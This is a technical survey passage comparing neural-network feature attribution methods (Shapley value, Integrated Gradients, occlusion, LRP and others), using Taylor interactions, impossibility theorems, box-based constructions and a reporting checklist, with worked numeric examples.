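f(x) − f(b) = Σ_i ψ(i) + Σ_S J(S)
```

Nobody has to calculate derivatives to find these effects. Deng and colleagues prove that J(S) equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that uses only outputs with features on or off. For two features it is

```
J = f(both) − f(x1 only) − f(x2 only) + f(neither)
```

In the example network this is 1 − (−1) − 3 + 0 = −1, the interaction to be assigned in the first worked example. The independent effects are −1 for x1 and 3 for x2.

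The main result is that each method's score for a feature is a weighted sum of these effects:

```
a_i = Σ_j w_ij · ψ(j) + Σ_S w_iS · J(S)
```

Here w_ij is the fraction of feature j's independent effect that goes to feature i, and w_iS is the fraction of the interaction among the features in S that goes to feature i. The methods differ in these weights.

Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a network that recognises study rooms from the objects in them:

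```
f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book      (each object is 1 if present, 0 if absent)
```

With all three objects present, the output is 5. The book contributes 3 by itself, and the remaining 2 comes from an interaction that requires all three objects. The Shapley value gives each object a third of that 2. Occlusion gives each object the full 2, because removing any one of them eliminates the interaction.

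| Method | Book | Desk | Lamp | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 11/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5 |
| Occlusion | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Integrated Gradients divides each Taylor term among its features in proportion to their powers. In this example all three objects have power 1, so it gives the same result as the Shapley value. For the term x1²·x2·x3², Integrated Gradients gives the features 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, whereas the Shapley value gives each 1/3. The framework can therefore be used to predict when the two methods will disagree, which was not possible from the ideas behind them. On smooth functions, with the same baseline, they can differ only if some interaction term has features with unequal powers.

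### Three principles and their verdicts

Deng and colleagues then propose three principles for a faithful attribution. *Low approximation error* requires it to cover nearly all the terms of the expansion. *No allocation to unrelated variables* requires each effect to go only to the features that produce it. *Complete allocation* requires the shares of each effect to add up to the whole effect.

By their reckoning, eight of the fourteen methods break at least one principle:

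- Occlusion breaks complete allocation, since it hands out the study room's interaction three times over. So does a variant that averages over several replacement values.
- Covering whole patches also credits unrelated variables. If the book and the desk are in one patch, removing it lowers the output by 5, and the desk's pixels get a score of 5 even though 3 of that is the book's own effect.
- The LRP alpha-beta rule and deep Taylor decomposition credit unrelated variables too.
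- Gradient times input, epsilon-LRP and Grad-CAM supposedly have a high approximation error, because they use only first-order terms.

The six that pass are Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, the Shapley value, both DeepLIFT rules and DeepSHAP, which applies the Shapley value layer by layer. (The project page for the journal version, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2024), *Unifying Fourteen Post-Hoc Attribution Methods With Taylor Interactions*, counts seven failures instead of eight.)

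The 2023 paper's explanation of gradient times input is flawed because it expands the function at the baseline, whereas gradient times input takes the slope at the input. In the study room, the paper's account would give the book only its independent effect, 3. With everything present, the slope for the book is actually 3 + 2 = 5, so gradient times input gives the book 5 and the desk and the lamp 2 each, as occlusion does. Here the method wrongly counts the interaction three times, whereas the paper says it leaves the interaction out.

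Similar trouble appears if we compare versions of the theory. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) covered seven methods in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, and they expanded the function at the input. Some of their verdicts were rather different:

| Method | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | ignores interactions | gives every interaction in full to each feature in it |
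| Epsilon-LRP | covers higher-order terms | covers only first-order terms |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | credits unrelated features | passes all three principles |
| Integrated Gradients | fails on its baseline | passes all three principles |

Occlusion did not change between 2020 and 2023. In the study room, expanding at the input, where all three objects are present, gives removing the book an independent effect of 5. Expanding at the empty room splits the same 5 into an independent effect of 3 and an interaction of 2. Both results are algebraically correct, so whether a method "ignores interactions" depends partly on the expansion point, which is another choice that the network doesn't determine.

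The verdict on Integrated Gradients changed between 2020 and 2023 because the principles changed. In 2020 the third principle required an unbiased baseline, one about equally far from every feature's actual value. A black baseline fails because it is far from white pixels and close to dark ones. Only Expected Gradients passed, using baselines made by adding noise to the input. Deng and colleagues also considered moving every feature by the same amount, which removes the bias, but they noted that this usually changes the output very little, leaving little to explain. By 2023 complete allocation had become the third principle, and the principles no longer covered the choice of baseline, although it affects the attributions as much as anything else does.

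Both versions report that methods satisfying more principles do better on other tests. In the 2023 version, methods that satisfied all three principles usually predicted the effects of perturbations better on handwritten digits and were slightly better at locating objects in photographs. Since two different sets of principles each correlate with the same two tests, the correlation is little help in judging which set is right. Deng and colleagues write that satisfying their principles does not make a method ideal.

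### Smooth networks in place of ReLU networks

A ReLU has a corner at zero and no Taylor expansion there. Deng and colleagues deal with this in a footnote: a network with softplus units, a smooth approximation of the ReLU, can provide insight into the ReLU network. The softplus function is

```
softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz)) / β
```

The softplus function, log(1 + exp(βz))/β, approaches the ReLU as β grows, but its Taylor series around z = 0 converges only for z between −π/β and π/β, an interval that shrinks as β grows. A close approximation of a ReLU network may therefore have no usable series at the input we want to explain.

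The example network is a fairly bad case. For all the separate terms to converge at (2, 1), starting from (0, 0), β can't be much above 1. With β = 1, the real network's output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, while the smooth network's rises only from 1.70 to 1.75, so an account of the smooth network would explain a change of just 0.05.

Part of the theory still holds. The independent effects and the interactions between sets of features are defined using only the network's outputs, so they exist for every network, as do the formulas for occlusion and the Shapley value. The finer division into powers fails, and the formulas for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT depend on it.

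The published checks don't settle how much this matters in practice. In 2020 the formulas, cut off after second-order terms, reproduced the attributions of a simple sigmoid network to within 3.5%, but for a convolutional network the discrepancy reached 40% with Integrated Gradients. Deng and colleagues attributed this to the second-order expansion, which approximated that network poorly, and their error measurements support that explanation. The 2023 paper reports errors below 3% for seven of the fourteen methods. It tested a polynomial and a sigmoid network, left out the convolutional one, and used noisy copies of the input as baselines. These results are some evidence that the algebra is right, but weak evidence about large ReLU networks with black baselines. The formulas for the propagation-based methods were not tested because those formulas describe one layer at a time.

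### Whether a common form selects a method

The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both satisfy the three principles, so the principles can't choose between (−3/2, 5/2) and (−2/3, 5/3) for the example network. In fact they choose very little. Every attribution that gives x1 and x2 their independent effects and divides the interaction between them has the form

```
x1:  −1 − w          x2:  3 − (1 − w)
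```

where w is x1's share of the interaction. The two scores add up to 1 whatever w is, and by varying w we can get any pair that adds up to 1. Setting w = −51 gives (50, −49), the absurd attribution that completeness failed to exclude at the start. It passes all three principles.

An obvious repair would be to require every share to lie between 0 and 1. This excludes (50, −49), but it excludes Integrated Gradients as well, since its score of −2/3 for x1 requires a share of −1/3. Smooth functions can have the same problem. Take

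```
f = 3·x1²·x2 − 2·x1·x2²
```

at (1, 1). The interaction is 1, and Integrated Gradients gives x1 4/3 of it and x2 −1/3. Within each term the shares are perfectly ordinary (2/3 and 1/3), but the two terms have opposite signs. So anyone who wants ordinary shares has to say whether they mean shares of each term or of the whole interaction, and Integrated Gradients passes on only one of these readings.

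Deng and colleagues say the choice depends on the task. They suggest the Shapley value may suit images better, because Integrated Gradients gives more of the interactions to pixels with large values, such as white ones. Their formula doesn't support this, because the shares depend on the powers in each term, not on brightness. With a black baseline, both methods give a black pixel zero.

They also believe that a system covering more methods is more likely to capture what is essential to attribution. Covering fourteen methods seems weaker evidence than they suggest, because a weighted sum with unrestricted weights can accommodate a great many procedures, good and bad. The framework is still useful in a narrower way, because it shows that when complete methods share a baseline, their disagreements come from how they divide interactions.

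### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) considered how people use attributions. Suppose someone wants to know whether the model behaves in a certain way near an input, for example whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score, and uses the attribution to answer yes or no. Their rule can be judged by its sensitivity, which is the rate of yes answers when the behaviour is present, and its specificity, which is the rate of no answers when it is absent. Tossing a coin gives rates that add up to 1.

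The theorem states that if the attribution method is complete and linear, no rule for reading it can guarantee a sum above 1. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. We can see why from four functions of a single feature, with the input at 2 and the baseline at 0:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2x − 2·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
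| 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| x − 2·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the two outputs. The first three functions therefore get the same score, although a small increase in x raises the first, does not change the second and lowers the third. The fourth gets a score of zero even though its output changes with x. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up a separate function of each feature, because each feature's score then comes from its own function.

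The result requires a class of possible models rich enough to contain functions that behave differently near the input but agree at the places that determine the attribution. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't, and for them the attribution does reveal the direction of the effect. The baseline must also lie outside the region that the question is about. Because the result concerns the worst case over all models in the class, it doesn't establish how often the inference goes wrong for trained networks.

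Much remains possible despite the theorem. The attributions in the table correctly measure how much the output differs from its value at the baseline. The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and it directly measures how the output responds to very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task concretely and then querying the model. Evaluating the first and third functions at 2.1 gives 2.1 and 1.9, which answers the question. Querying can take many evaluations for larger regions and many features, but it tests the relevant behavior directly.

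The theorem isn't about disagreement among methods. In the table above, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and the Shapley value agree on every function, and none of them reveals the slope. Later papers have overstated the theorem. Sarpong and Commey, for example, present it as showing that no method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties, and that disagreement among methods is therefore mathematically unavoidable.

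### Building attributions from boxes

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, blame the axioms. They consider methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy (a feature the model ignores gets zero), and whose scores change only a little when the model does. For a smooth model, they prove that every such attribution equals a gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder no larger than

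```
L · d · M / 2
```

where d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature, and L measures how strongly the attribution reacts to changes in the model. They conclude that the axioms are too restrictive and tend to produce similar attributions, and they suggest that the known faults of gradient times input may carry over to every method that satisfies them.

This is right for a nearly linear model, but the bound rules out almost nothing for the networks people want to explain. The bound is already loose for a colour picture of the usual size, which has about 150,000 features. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the argument to ReLU networks by smoothing the corners, but the curvature at a corner grows without limit as the smoothing gets finer, and the bound grows with it. On the example network, gradient times input gives (0, 2) and the Shapley value gives (−3/2, 5/2), which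 do not seem too similar.

Their alternative keeps linearity and drops the other axioms. It starts from the simplest models, which return 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Someone decides how to attribute the output of each box, and since sums of boxes can approximate any continuous function, linearity and a continuity condition extend the decision to the whole model. For two features between 0 and 1, one natural choice for the boxes leads to

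```
score of x1 = average of f(x1, y) over all y
score of x2 = average of f(y, x2) over all y
```

This is the partial dependence plot, a standard tool in statistics. The approach has the advantage that the basic judgement is about a model simple enough to think through.

Without the dropped axioms, however, a method can give credit to a variable that the model ignores. For the model f = x1 at the input (1, 1), the formula gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 1/2. Subtracting the model's average output from both scores would give (1/2, 0), which the framework permits but doesn't require. In general, choosing a method in this framework means choosing how to weight the model's outputs over the whole input space, which leaves more freedom than the axioms did.

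Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose to narrow the choice by optimising a measure of quality. Their worked example is recall, the proportion of the features a linear model uses that get a large score. As they acknowledge, measuring recall requires knowing in advance which features the model uses. Recall is also too easy to satisfy, since giving every feature the same large score achieves perfect recall. They discuss precision, which would penalise this, in an appendix.

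The continuity condition requires that two models with nearly the same outputs get nearly the same attributions. The Shapley value meets it because it is a weighted sum of outputs. The gradient and Integrated Gradients don't, because a ripple too small to notice in the output can have very steep slopes. *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) relies on a similar theorem about linear and continuous functions but includes Integrated Gradients, along with SHAP and LIME. The two accounts can differ because continuity depends on how we measure the distance between models, and *GRALIS* allows a separate choice for each method. *GRALIS* still excludes standard Grad-CAM because the method's final ReLU makes it non-linear.

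Fanale also introduces a method that combines Shapley weights with a path like that of Integrated Gradients. The new method isn't complete, although the two it combines are. When the model is a sum of plain products, as in the study room, the scores for an interaction among d features add up to only 1/d of its true value. The study room's scores would total 11/3 instead of 5. Fanale gives an exact formula for the shortfall, so a user can calculate its size.

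### Reporting the assumptions

Sarpong and Commey draw the opposite lesson from all this variety. They write: "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They therefore want people who publish attributions to report the choices behind them. Their checklist has ten items:

1. the model and the output to explain;
2. what counts as a feature, and how the picture displays the scores;
3. the baseline;
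4. the meaning of absence, or the kind of perturbation;
5. the path or the sampling scheme;
6. the axioms that the method satisfies;
7. the number of samples and the random seeds;
8. the result of a randomisation test;
9. a measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. the known ways in which the method can fail in this setting.

Several disputes in this literature would have been shorter if everyone had reported such details. For instance, whether Integrated Gradients passes the randomisation test depends on whether the map shows signed or absolute scores, which the second item covers. A reader who knows the baseline can also tell when two papers have explained different things.

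The weakness of a reporting checklist is that researchers can fully report a bad choice. A guided-backpropagation map would comply if researchers filled in all ten items, including a note that it failed the eighth. Sarpong and Commey are also not quite consistent. They call baseline dependence correct behaviour as long as researchers state the baseline, but they also write that a zero baseline is almost always wrong for images. The second claim is probably good advice, but it requires a standard for judging baselines, which a list of things to report can't provide.

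They intend the checklist to help readers decide whether an attribution suits the question at hand, but it has no item for stating that question. Their own list of common misreadings shows why it needs one. One misreading is that raising a feature by one unit changes the prediction by that feature's score. Even if a bank reported all ten items for its Integrated Gradients scores, a rejected applicant would still not know whether earning more would help.
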